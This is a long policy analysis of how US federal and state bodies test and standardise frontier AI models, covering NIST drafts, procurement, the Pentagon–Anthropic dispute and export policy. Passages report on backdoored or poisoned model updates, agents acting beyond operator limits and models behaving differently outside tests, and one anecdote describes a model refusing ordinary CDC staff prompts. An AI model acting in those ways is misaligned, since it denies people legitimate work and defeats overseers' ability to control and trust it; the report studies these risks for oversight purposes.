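Neither law limits what a model may be able to do, and neither makes the developer submit it to a government test. The developer writes its own thresholds into its plan and then has to follow them. A state can verify much of this with lawyers, who can demand documents, compare what the company did with what it promised, and listen to employees, whom California's law protects if they report a danger. These checks make it risky for a company to publish a plan and ignore it.

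However, a lawyer can't verify the plan's technical claims. If a developer reports that its model gives novices no useful help with biological weapons, the state must either accept the claim or find someone who can test it, and neither law sets up a testing laboratory. California or New York could ask CAISI for help, but President Trump signed an order in December 2025 aimed at curbing state regulation of AI, so a federal agency may not be free to give it. California's incident reporting rules also probably don't cover a bypass that has harmed nobody, like the one Amazon found.

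In a September 2026 accord, six AI companies promised the White House internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. These measures are closer to company governance than to model testing. At the time, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

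An auditor could verify most of these promises from a company's records, including that the team exists, that it ran the required tests and that the board committee saw the results. To judge whether the tests were any good, the auditor would need some of the same specialists and access that CAISI needs. The audit's value also depends on who chooses the auditor and whether anyone outside the company reads the report. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, as companies usually do for their accounts, the government would still have to check some of the audits itself. The accord creates no legal duty, so a company that broke its promises would mainly risk bad publicity and the government's displeasure.

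That displeasure is a serious threat after June. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. The threat gives the voluntary arrangements some force, but companies can't tell which test results would lead to a directive. It may also make them less willing to look for bad results or share them. Amazon reported a flaw in a product made by a company it had invested in, and within about a day the product was offline worldwide. The next company to find a flaw may tell only the developer.

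## What do the gaps mean for standards?

NIST has published much guidance on AI, but none of it sets a result that a frontier model must achieve. Most of it offers methods or vocabulary, and several of the most relevant documents are still drafts. A shortage of staff and access explains part of this. The rest is because the science is too young to support a pass mark, and more money would change that only slowly. Meanwhile, companies, industry groups and foreign bodies are settling many of the details.

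### How the United States makes a standard

Private organisations write most American technical standards, and a 1995 law tells federal agencies to use those standards where practical instead of writing their own. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a nonprofit, accredits these organisations and represents the country in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In AI, a standard typically comes about like this:

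1. Researchers at NIST and elsewhere study a problem. NIST may hold workshops or ask companies and academics in writing what they already do.
2. NIST publishes a draft guideline and takes public comments, usually for one to three months.
3. NIST revises the draft and publishes a final version, which binds nobody.
4. A private standards body takes up some of the guidance. Its committee, made up largely of engineers from interested companies, negotiates a text until nearly everyone can accept it.
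5. Buyers, insurers or regulators start to require the standard, and laboratories or auditors check products and companies against it.

NIST controls only the second and third steps. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the agency's role as hosting technical meetings, looking for gaps and writing voluntary guidelines "to inform industry-led standardization". NIST staff on the committees can only persuade other members.

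In encryption, by contrast, NIST chooses the algorithms itself, with help from outside cryptographers, and civilian federal agencies have to use them. A laboratory can check a product by feeding it known inputs and comparing the outputs with the right answers. Much of the world follows these standards voluntarily, partly because NIST has employed good cryptographers for decades. So a body without regulatory power can still lead if others trust its technical work.

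Nothing comparable exists for frontier models, and the committees are spread across many organizations. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, names eight organizations working on AI standards, besides various industry groups. She found less direct duplication than one might expect between the two she examined, W3C and the IETF, which set technical standards for the web and the internet. Having many organizations may therefore be healthy, but a center with a few dozen people can't follow every committee, let alone bring test results to each.

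### What one requirement would need

Suppose a standard required that a model give "no meaningful help with a chemical weapon". Hardly anyone would object to the aim. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft also known as AI 800-1, contains much of the raw material for such a requirement. It also shows how much a committee would have to define before a laboratory could certify anything:

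1. **The user.** The draft distinguishes an organised violent group with some funding, a scientist with a doctorate, and a lone actor with little expertise. A model could help one of them a great deal and another hardly at all.
2. **The weapon and the task.** Releasing a known chemical in a transport hub requires different skills from designing a new one. Each plan is also a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them.
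3. **The baseline.** The draft is concerned with the risk that a model adds to existing tools, so the committee has to say which tools the user already has.
4. **The amount of help that is meaningful.** Somebody has to choose a number.
5. **The version of the model.** Testers could examine it with or without its filters, and with or without extra tools and training.
6. **The substitute task.** Nobody can ask volunteers to make a nerve agent, so they would have to make something harmless that is about as difficult.
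7. **The grading.** Experts need a common rule for deciding when an answer or a laboratory result would have been good enough for an attacker.

The fourth item is hard because the same model can pass or fail depending on how a committee defines meaningful help. Suppose an attack takes five steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is about 3.1%. If a model raises the chance on one step to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 5.6%. The model would pass if the committee defined meaningful help as a gain of at least 5 percentage points, but fail if the threshold were a 50% increase in the attacker's chances.

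The number also determines the cost of the test. To certify a model, a laboratory has to show that the uplift is below the limit, which is different from failing to find any. If a fraction p of novices succeed at the substitute task without the model, and the limit is an uplift of d, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.84 gives a model with no uplift at all an 80% chance of passing. With p at 10% and d at 5 points, each group needs about 445 people. At $5,000 per person, the trial would cost about $4.5 million, nearly half of what Congress gives CAISSI in a year. With a limit of 10 points, about 110 people per group would be enough.

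NIST suggests starting with inexpensive tests and moving to costly ones only if the results are inconclusive or worrying. This would save money on weak models, because a model that can't answer questions much easier than the real task probably can't help with the real task either. But frontier models are the most likely to do well on the easy questions, so they would often need the expensive trial.

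A committee can settle some of these items by voting, but only experiments can show whether success with a harmless chemical predicts success with a dangerous one. The people who know most about real attempts to make chemical weapons often work for the government.

### What NIST has produced so far

None of NIST's main AI documents and programmes supplies a pass mark for a model:

| Work | Status in early December 2026 | What it gives |
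|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Published January 2023 | Vocabulary and a management method |
| AI 800-1, on misuse risk | Second draft, January 2025 | Method |
| AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks | First draft, January 2026 | Method |
| AI 800-3, on statistics | Published 2026 | Method |
| AI 800-4, on monitoring after deployment | Published March 2026 | Vocabulary and a list of open problems |
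| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Began February 2026 | Meetings, research and early papers |
| Incident practices | Version 1.0, October 2026 | Vocabulary and method |
| SP 2400-102, on attacks against AI | Draft, November 2026 | Vocabulary |
| SP 2400-801, on uplift | First draft, November 2026 | Method |
| AI consortium | Six task groups | A forum |

The AI Risk Management Framework is the oldest and probably the best known. Congress asked for it before ChatGPT existed, and NIST wrote it for any organisation using any kind of AI. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. Under "measure", an organisation is supposed to choose suitable metrics, but the framework doesn't provide them or set an acceptable score. NIST added a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. A year later, the AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation,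 diversity and climate change. NIST still listed the framework in September 2026, along with a proposal for a version tailored to critical infrastructure.

ISO/IEC 42001, a private international standard from December 2023, comes closer to a pass mark because auditors can certify a company against it. Schlenoff placed the framework alongside it in a keynote for ANSI's 2026 summit. But the certificate covers how a company manages AI, so a company could hold one and still release a model that was very good at designing poisons.

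AI 800-1 deals directly with frontier models. It sets seven objectives for developers, from identifying possible misuse before training to disclosing how they manage the risk. Each developer decides how much risk is acceptable. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) put risk thresholds first among five changes the group wanted. In its comments on the first draft, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) had instead asked NIST to acknowledge the limits of current measurements and label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking. Both groups had noticed that NIST couldn't say which results were good enough.

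AI 800-2 is narrower, covering how to choose benchmarks that computers can run and score automatically, how to run them and how to report the results. NIST calls the practices "preliminary" and asked readers which were established and which were only emerging. The guidance would make two laboratories' reports easier to compare, but the laboratories could still choose different tests.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts post-release monitoring into six categories, such as whether a system still works as intended and whether it is secure against attack. It draws on 87 papers and on workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Workshop participants repeatedly asked for guidance on methods, from field studies to incident tracking. The report records those requests but leaves the methods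 for later.

### Agents and incidents

Work on AI agents is at an earlier stage. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) reported in January that CAISI was asking for information on how to measure and improve agents' security. The AI Agent Standards Initiative followed on 17 February. NIST convenes companies and does research, while the National Science Foundation funds work on open-source software that lets agents communicate.

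Agent identity is one practical problem. If an agent asks a bank to move money, the bank needs to know whose agent it is and what its owner has allowed it to do. NIST took comments on a concept paper about this until April, and by late October it had reached the second post in a blog series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* had promised research and guidelines "in the months ahead", so this is slow but not obviously late. Schlenoff's timeline, which runs to February 2026, notes that no consensus standards for agents existed yet.

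*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, is the most concrete of NIST's recent documents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. An incident in which an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving doesn't count, because the agent was following somebody's instructions. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

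The document sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. For example, a laboratory should give an agent access only to what its task requires, route the agent's network traffic through a monitored gateway and be able to shut the agent down quickly. The laboratory should also assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in its security. An engineer could act on most of this the day they read it, which is unusual for AI guidance.

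The agencies advise each organisation to set its own severity scores for incidents, and leave common scores to future work. Two laboratories could therefore rate identical incidents differently. A law that required companies to report "serious" incidents would need to define its own severity scale.

NIST is also working on shared terms. NIST (2026) is taking comments until 18 December on a draft that classifies attacks on AI systems and the defences against them. In May, Raunak and Cihon (2026) were still presenting two proposed definitions of an "AI incident" at a NIST workshop. Shared terms matter because nobody can add up incident reports from companies that define "incident" differently.

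The AI consortium brings companies and other outside experts into this work. CAISI held one of the workshops behind AI 800-4 with the consortium, which can also provide expertise that the center couldn't afford to hire. The consortium doesn't issue standards, and its current focus, according to NIST, is AI innovation and adoption.

### Slow drafts and fast releases

AI 800-1 has been pending the longest. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* dates the first consultation to August 2024 and the end of the second to 15 March 2025. Almost 21 months later, NIST's list of the center's updates still shows only the second draft.

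Thin staffing may be one reason, but politics is probably a bigger one. NIST released the second draft on 15 January 2025 and based it partly on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked five days later. The center then got a new name and new priorities, and even with a larger staff, a long guideline on misuse risk would no longer have fitted those priorities very well.

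AI 800-4 better illustrates limited capacity. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, and the report was published in March 2026. Four of its eight authors had left NIST by then. Ten months is respectable for a government report, but OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 in the meantime.

Frontier models can improve substantially during even a short consultation. On CAISI's ability scale, the score of the best American models rose by nearly 60 points a month between August 2025 and April 2026. At that rate, the best model's odds of solving a given task roughly doubled during the 60-day comment period on AI 800-2. Such a change could make a list of recommended benchmarks outdated, but advice to report the number of attempts would still apply.

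The incident practices show that the government can move faster. The three agencies published their advice in mid-October 2026, less than three months after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed serious incidents in late July. They had existing cybersecurity guidance to build on, and NIST had already held a workshop on AI incidents in May. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November after the practices had come out, reports that more than 400 people took part. As far as the record shows, the agencies also skipped the usual public draft. That is reasonable for voluntary advice in an emergency, but it would be hard for a committee writing a formal standard.

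### Where the knowledge comes from

NIST's guidelines depend on its tests. NIST's Bergman says in GovCIO's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* that the agency learns from experts in each field what they need, supports them with pilots and evaluations, and turns the lessons into papers and guidelines. A center that runs few tests of one kind will have little to write about them. For instance, CAISI has published no uplift trial of its own, so its draft on uplift presumably relies heavily on others' experience.

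The companies have much of that experience. The practices in AI 800-2 reflect CAISI's work with leading American AI organisations, as well as research at NIST and elsewhere. Working with these companies is sensible because nobody else has tested so many frontier models. But guidance based on that work will tend to cover the kinds of access that companies grant. If CAISI has never studied a closed model's internal logs, it can hardly recommend how an auditor should read them. Rao and colleagues list the lack of shared information about data, model components and incidents as one of the main obstacles to monitoring.

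The same imbalance exists on the private committees. A large developer can send several engineers who have run a test hundreds of times. Even in good faith, they may prefer a test that suits their own product, because it is the one they know. A government scientist who has only read the proposal will find it much harder to object than one who has run the test on five companies' models and can point out that it works badly on three of them.

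People from outside the technology industry are even scarcer. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told GovCIO that it has historically been difficult to involve a wide range of professionals. A standard on chemical weapons written without enough chemists might give a precise measurement of the wrong step in the process.

### Results that a committee can't see

The NSA's hacking threshold for covered frontier models is the closest thing the federal government has to a pass mark for a model. Exceeding it leads only to a review, but it is a fixed level on a defined test, which no NIST document provides. Because the test and the level are classified, standards committees can't adopt them and private laboratories can't repeat the measurement. Giving a few American engineers security clearances wouldn't solve the problem, because the committees often have foreign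 members.

Two kinds of knowledge that a good standard needs are held by different organizations. The NSA may know which hacking skills matter most in practice, but CAISI and the private bodies have to write the public tests. As a partial remedy for chemical and biological risks, NIST's AI 800-1 suggests that government agencies give developers suitable threat profiles. The government could go further and use its secret knowledge to choose a harmless substitute for a dangerous task, then publish only the substitute.

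Outsiders would have to trust that choice, and they have some reason for caution. In 2014 NIST removed a random-number generator from its cryptographic guidance after reports that the NSA had built a weakness into it. Foreign companies in particular might hesitate to adopt an AI test based on evidence only the NSA has seen. The incident practices avoid this problem, even though the NSA helped write them, because readers can judge for themselves whether a monitored gateway is a good idea.

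### Who sets the norm in the meantime

Companies don't wait for NIST when they need a rule. Anthropic, for example, has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks. If Anthropic and its partners agree on the scale and start using it, a later government scale would have to be clearly better to replace it.

Industry groups are doing the same for agents. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, the head of the FIDO Alliance, calls on industry to establish open standards that let a seller verify that a person authorised an agent's purchase. The alliance is an industry association that develops standards for logging in without passwords, so it has relevant experience but also an obvious interest in setting the new standards.

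How much the gaps matter for a standard depends on who suffers if the standard is poor. If agents from two companies can't communicate, both companies lose customers, so industry has good reasons to get that standard right with little government help. If a test for chemical misuse is too lenient, most of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. The companies still care, at least about their reputation, but they have less incentive to pay for a stricter test. CAISI's scarce staff would therefore probably do more good working on tests of dangerous capabilities than on rules for shopping agents.

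Foreign bodies could also end up setting the standards. The European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models, so European officials have to decide what counts as an adequate evaluation. A developer that sells in Europe may find it simplest to run the same tests everywhere. Britain already influences testing at CAISI, which runs its agent tests in UK AISI's software. It is reasonable to use a good free tool, but its default settings can become the norm without anyone formally agreeing to them.

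### The case for waiting

A standard can also be set too early. In AI 800-1, NIST gave the science benchmark GPQA as an example of a widely used public test. By spring 2026, leading models scored 90% or more on its hardest subset. If a committee had written a GPQA score into a standard in early 2025, laboratories might still be running a test that barely distinguishes leading models. Similarly, CAISI could relax the rule that its staff found too strict in their test on flaws in web applications. A committee might have needed a year to make that change, and companies that had designed their products around the old rule would have had a reason to resist it.

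Supporters of waiting also argue that developers know their systems best. NIST partly agrees, writing in AI 800-1 that initial developers have the most insight into a model's design and baseline capabilities. An official who has used a model for two weeks could easily prescribe a test that the model's developers know is meaningless.

These are good arguments against fixing pass marks now, but weaker ones against standardising definitions and reports. A rule that testers must disclose the number of attempts, the tools and the margin of error would have been useful in 2024 and still would be today. Definitions are also easy to revise, and NIST has labelled its draft on attacks as a 2026 edition. Developers' knowledge is mostly of their own models. They know less about their rivals' models, and much less about what a hostile state or a terrorist group can already do.

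GovCIO's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* describes a NIST proposal to specify what a standard should achieve and then measure whether it does. For a test of AI models, the committee could begin by giving five laboratories the same model and the same draft instructions. If their results differed by 20 points, the committee would know that the test was not yet ready to include in the standard. Chemists have long compared laboratories in this way. The method works only if enough independent laboratories can run the test, and the United States may not have five that can test for the most dangerous capabilities.

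## Can agencies test the AI they buy?

A voluntary standard becomes binding when a buyer writes it into a contract, so as a customer the government could demand tests that it has no power to demand as a regulator. Agencies can already test whether a model does their own work well, and the Pentagon does this before it deploys a new model. Agencies are much less able to find rare failures, hidden behaviour or dangerous abilities. In the biggest dispute so far over a frontier model it had bought, the government relied on distrust of the vendor rather than on a test of the model.

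### Where a test could fit into a purchase

Agencies usually buy access to a frontier model through a cloud provider, a contractor or the developer. Someone could test the model at several points:

1. The agency tries out models on a shared government platform or in a pilot with some of its staff.
2. Security assessors check the cloud service that will host the model.
3. The agency compares the offers, and can give each vendor's model the same sample tasks.
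4. The contract sets the performance the agency expects and says who may test for it.
5. The agency monitors the model in use and tests again when the vendor replaces it.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, set the basic rules in 2025. Its April memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, encourages agencies to test what vendors offer and to write continued monitoring into their contracts. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires testing before "high-impact" uses, such as deciding who gets a benefit, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirement. An agency that can't inspect the model may send it questions and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. The second method takes the agency little effort, but the vendor runs the test and gets to see the questions. Neither memorandum sets a minimum score for models,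 and neither covers national security systems.

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the cloud service. Its assessors look at things like who can log in, how the service encrypts data and how the provider handles security flaws. Anthropic's model Claude received approval at FedRAMP's High level in June 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Approval shows that a service protects an agency's data, but a chatbot could get it even if many of its answers were made up.

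An agency can easily find some faults by testing a model with its own questions. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this. A short trial with a hundred typical CDC questions would probably have revealed the problem before anyone depended on the model.

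### USAi and CAISSI's advice

In 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA) announced the launch of USAi, a secure platform where agencies can try models from different companies at no cost. More than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year, according to *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026).

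NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) announced on 18 March that CAISI had agreed to support this work under a memorandum of understanding. The tests are supposed to cover performance, security and functionality in the work that federal employees do. For instance, an agency might check whether a model can summarise a citizen's complaint without leaving out the main point. CAISI provides tools and advice on methods, and helps GSA choose benchmarks and interpret scores. GSA and the agencies would do most of the testing. CAISI and GSA also plan to write guidelines and checklists for other agencies, along with tools for measuring how a model performs after deployment.

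This division of labour is sensible, because a center with a few dozen people can't test chatbots for 40 agencies. CAISI's advice on margins of error and cheating would also help officials who have never run an evaluation. But neither body appears to have published a result, though agencies may have seen some privately. NIST's list of CAISI's news included the agreement in early December but no USAi evaluation or checklist.

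Political decisions can also disrupt the platform. On 27 February, after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, GSA told them that USAi would suspend all of the company's models immediately. Agencies could no longer use the platform to compare Claude with its rivals. A court blocked the order in March, but the platform is of limited use for comparing models if a leading one can be removed within hours for reasons unrelated to its performance.

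### NIST's tests with unpublished data

A different part of NIST, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 24 July 2026. An organisation supplies a dataset that nobody else can see and a task to perform on it. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the test and publishes the scores, according to the programme's road map (NIST, 2026). Developers can't train on the questions, and the organisation learns how the models perform on its own data without building a test. NIST wants to eventually include sensitive but unclassified operational data, which could make AITE very useful to agencies.

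The programme began with three subjects and results from one model. NIST's *AITE Overview* identifies it only as "Example Model 1", an open-source model from autumn 2025. These are the tasks and the scores in NIST's *AITE Test Results*, where lower is better:

| Subject | What the model has to do | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots, tiny structures that can hold single electrons | Judge whether a chart of electrical measurements shows one dot, two or none | 641 | 0.27 (mean squared error) |
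| Human genome | Judge from an image whether a list of genetic variants is correct | 10,000 | 0.56 (average error rate) |
| Public safety | Judge whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | 0.07 (weighted cost of errors) |

The genome score combines how often the model rejects a correct list and how often it accepts an incorrect one. A coin toss would score 0.50, so the model did slightly worse than chance, and the margin of error of about 0.01 is too small for bad luck to explain the difference. The quantum-dot score may also be no better than guessing. If NIST averages the squared error over the three possible answers, a model that always gave each answer a probability of one-third would score 0.22 or less. These results come from one unnamed model, so they can't show how today's frontier models would do, but they do show why a buyer with specialised work shouldn't rely on a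 general benchmark.

AITE measures usefulness more than danger because its tasks come from people who want the work done. Each of the first three tests requires a judgement about images. The models aren't given tools and several hours to attack a network, and nobody tries to get past their safeguards. NIST publishes the results with the submitting organisation's name, which is much more suitable for a genome test than for a test of weapons knowledge. Developers can also choose not to take part if they expect an embarrassing score.

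The programme is still very small. NIST plans to grow it from a few tests to hundreds, but gives no dates and says the pace depends on capacity and interest. In its *FAQs*, NIST warns that nobody should expect similar results on new data and tasks, and that a score is not an endorsement. An agency should treat a good AITE score as a reason to run its own trial.

### What the Pentagon showed about Claude

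Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses. When Anthropic refused, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the dispute went to two courts.

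The Pentagon made its technical case in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Its own rules required a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the model could "drift" as the company added data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the government's record that explained how any of this would technically happen. Its ruling mentions no test in which Claude showed any of these faults.

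Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a model doesn't change once it is on the Pentagon's systems. The company can't see the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. To change Claude's behaviour, it has to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before approving. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its responses with a baseline and with what people would say. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests. In this case, an agency was independently testing a frontier model it had bought, and Michael's memorandum didn't explain why the agency's tests weren't good enough.

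The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic had access to deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining case rested on distrust of Anthropic. It argued that a hostile vendor might deliver a poisoned update.

That possibility is hard to exclude by testing. Suppose a vendor hid a behaviour that only one prompt in a million would trigger. A tester who tried 100,000 random prompts would have about a 10% chance of finding it. Tests of every other vendor's model have the same limit, so it can't justify excluding only Anthropic. The government needed evidence that Anthropic was more likely than other vendors to hide such behaviour, and its own actions suggested the opposite. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

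The courts reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the designation under one law was illegal and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found no articulable basis for suspecting sabotage. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld Claude's exclusion under the other law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that using Claude in its systems posed a risk the law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

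At the May hearing, one of the two judges in the majority said the model was unpredictable and the other called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions fit all frontier models. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer presented trust as the main issue. The ruling therefore seems to let the Pentagon exclude a model under this law without measuring how it differs from competing models.

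The Pentagon has a better argument that doesn't depend on testing Claude. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* contends that a vendor that can withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. This is a fair concern about any sole supplier and a reason to keep several, but it is little evidence of how Claude behaves.

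Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the ruling for relying on a dictionary in key places when Congress's own words suggest it had other threats in mind. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case.

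### Who can verify that a system is controllable?

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which the president signed in early June 2026, covers the agencies that OMB's two memoranda largely leave out. The Congressional Research Service reports that NSPM-11 requires these agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum also calls for rigorous testing and verification, and lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policy, according to Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

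An agency can measure reliability on its own tasks. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, the agency needs about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure. This is easy for sorting e-mails but very expensive if an agent needs an hour for each attempt. Testing robustness requires attacking the system or feeding it bad data, as CAISI does when it tries to hijack agents. "Steerable" presumably means that the model follows instructions, and "controllable" that its operators can correct or stop it. Testers can check both in a simulation, but nobody can yet reliably show that a model will behave the same way when it doesn't identify the situation as a test. A vendor could also satisfy the word "designed" by describing its controls without showing that they work.

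NSPM-11 directs the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on securing advanced AI, which could include joint testing. The Congressional Research Service doesn't list the Commerce Department among them, so CAISI may have no formal role, although it could contribute through its existing links with these agencies. The Pentagon already tests new models before use and seems the most likely body to verify the ones it buys. It hasn't said publicly what test result would show that a model is controllable.

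A reliability test might have narrowed the dispute with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, a view the company based on its training and testing of the model. The two sides could have agreed on a simulated test of how often Claude picks the wrong target, then argued about the result. A test couldn't have settled their disagreement over surveillance, which was about what the government should be allowed to do.

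### Buying without a test

An agency that can't test a model has to rely on the vendor's claims, and vendors report the benchmarks on which they do well. DeepSeek V4, for example, looked much closer to the best American models on the company's benchmarks than on CAISI's. An agency couldn't have learned this from the vendor's documents.

Agencies that do test may repeat one another's work. If 40 agencies each spend 200 hours evaluating the same model, they use 8,000 hours, or about four years of one person's work. If they instead shared one 1,000-hour test and then each spent 50 hours on checks, the total would be 3,000 hours. Some repetition is useful because a second team may catch the first team's mistakes, but few agencies can spare 200 hours for every new model.

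The lack of tests is most awkward when the buying criteria are political. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. In December, OMB's memorandum M-26-04 told agencies how to put this into their contracts. It relies largely on vendor documents and a way for users to report bad answers. Truthfulness is partly testable because many questions have known answers, but neutrality is much harder to test. If a model is asked whether the government should raise the minimum wage, it might list the arguments on each side, and one official would call that balanced while another would call it evasive. The choice of questions also affects the result, because a model may seem to lean one way on guns and the other way on trade.

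There is no accepted test of political neutrality to settle such a disagreement, and CAISI's tests for Chinese Communist Party narratives can't serve as one. Vendors accused of bias and officials trying to apply the rule in good faith therefore have no agreed way to show whether a model complies. The February order against Anthropic, in which the president called the company "woke", didn't rely on the neutrality rule, but it shows how quickly agencies may drop a vendor on political grounds.

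### What contracts, pilots and competition can do

Governments have long bought complicated products they couldn't fully test, and the usual commercial protections also work for AI. A contract can set a maximum error rate, require notice before the vendor replaces the model, and let the agency leave without a penalty. To enforce the maximum error rate, the agency has to measure errors, and it can estimate the rate by checking a sample of the model's work, as it would with a human contractor's.

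Pilots are probably the most useful protection for ordinary office work. If 50 employees each use a model 20 times a day for 20 working days, the agency gets 20,000 trials on its own tasks. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses should appear about 20 times, and somebody will probably notice it, but one that occurs once in 100,000 uses has only about an 18% chance of appearing. Missing such a rare fault may be acceptable in a tool that drafts letters, but not in one that helps to control weapons. Pilots also reveal little about how well the model would withstand a hijacking attempt, because the employees aren't trying to hijack it.

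Because vendors compete, an agency can drop one without technical proof of a fault. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to pick the one it wanted and could have removed Claude through ordinary procurement. Competition also gives vendors a reason to fix faults that customers can see, such as refusing the CDC's questions. It does much less about faults that customers can't see or that all the vendors share. If every leading model is vulnerable to the same kind of hijacking, an agency that changes vendors will pay for the move without removing the vulnerability.

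## Do the gaps weaken American leadership in AI?

Weak federal testing has probably reduced American influence over AI standards to some extent, but there is little sign that it has reduced American companies' sales. Foreign governments have as much trouble as American agencies in judging the models they buy, and the US government publishes little that would help them. They could use British or European tests instead. But American companies built their lead while the federal government did very little testing, and foreign buyers had a more obvious reason to worry than weak testing in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from two American models overnight.

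### Where testing fits in the stack

The AI "stack" is the set of layers that an AI service depends on. Chips go into data centers, developers train and run models there, and other companies build applications on the models, such as software that helps doctors read scans. Standards join the layers, for instance by fixing how an application sends requests to a model. The White House also counts standards as part of the stack, according to MeriTalk. Government evaluation of models matters much more at some layers than at others:

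| Layer | Main checks now | What government evaluation could add |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export licences | Almost nothing directly |
| Data centers | Security conditions in export deals, cloud security assessments | An idea of how much harm a stolen model could do |
| Models | Tests by developers, governments and private evaluators | Independent findings on abilities, safeguards and hidden behaviour |
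| Applications | The buyer's own trials | Methods for running those trials |
| Standards | Negotiation in committees | Evidence of which tests work |

The American lead in chips comes from volume. IFP cites estimates that China produced between 200,000 and 805,000 AI chips in 2025, and expected American vendors to produce about 11 million. The government manages this lead through licences. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a November rule that restricts sales to third-party data centers in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries.

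A week later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) described a deal for up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, two-thirds of them for data centers that American companies will operate. Its conditions cover physical access, remote access and checks on customers' identity. Here the buyer has to satisfy the seller about security, and the announcement doesn't mention any tests of American models.

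### The export programme

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Its purpose, as CyberScoop quotes the order, includes ensuring that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". It works like this:

1. Companies form a consortium under an American lead company and offer a package that covers hardware, data, models, security and applications.
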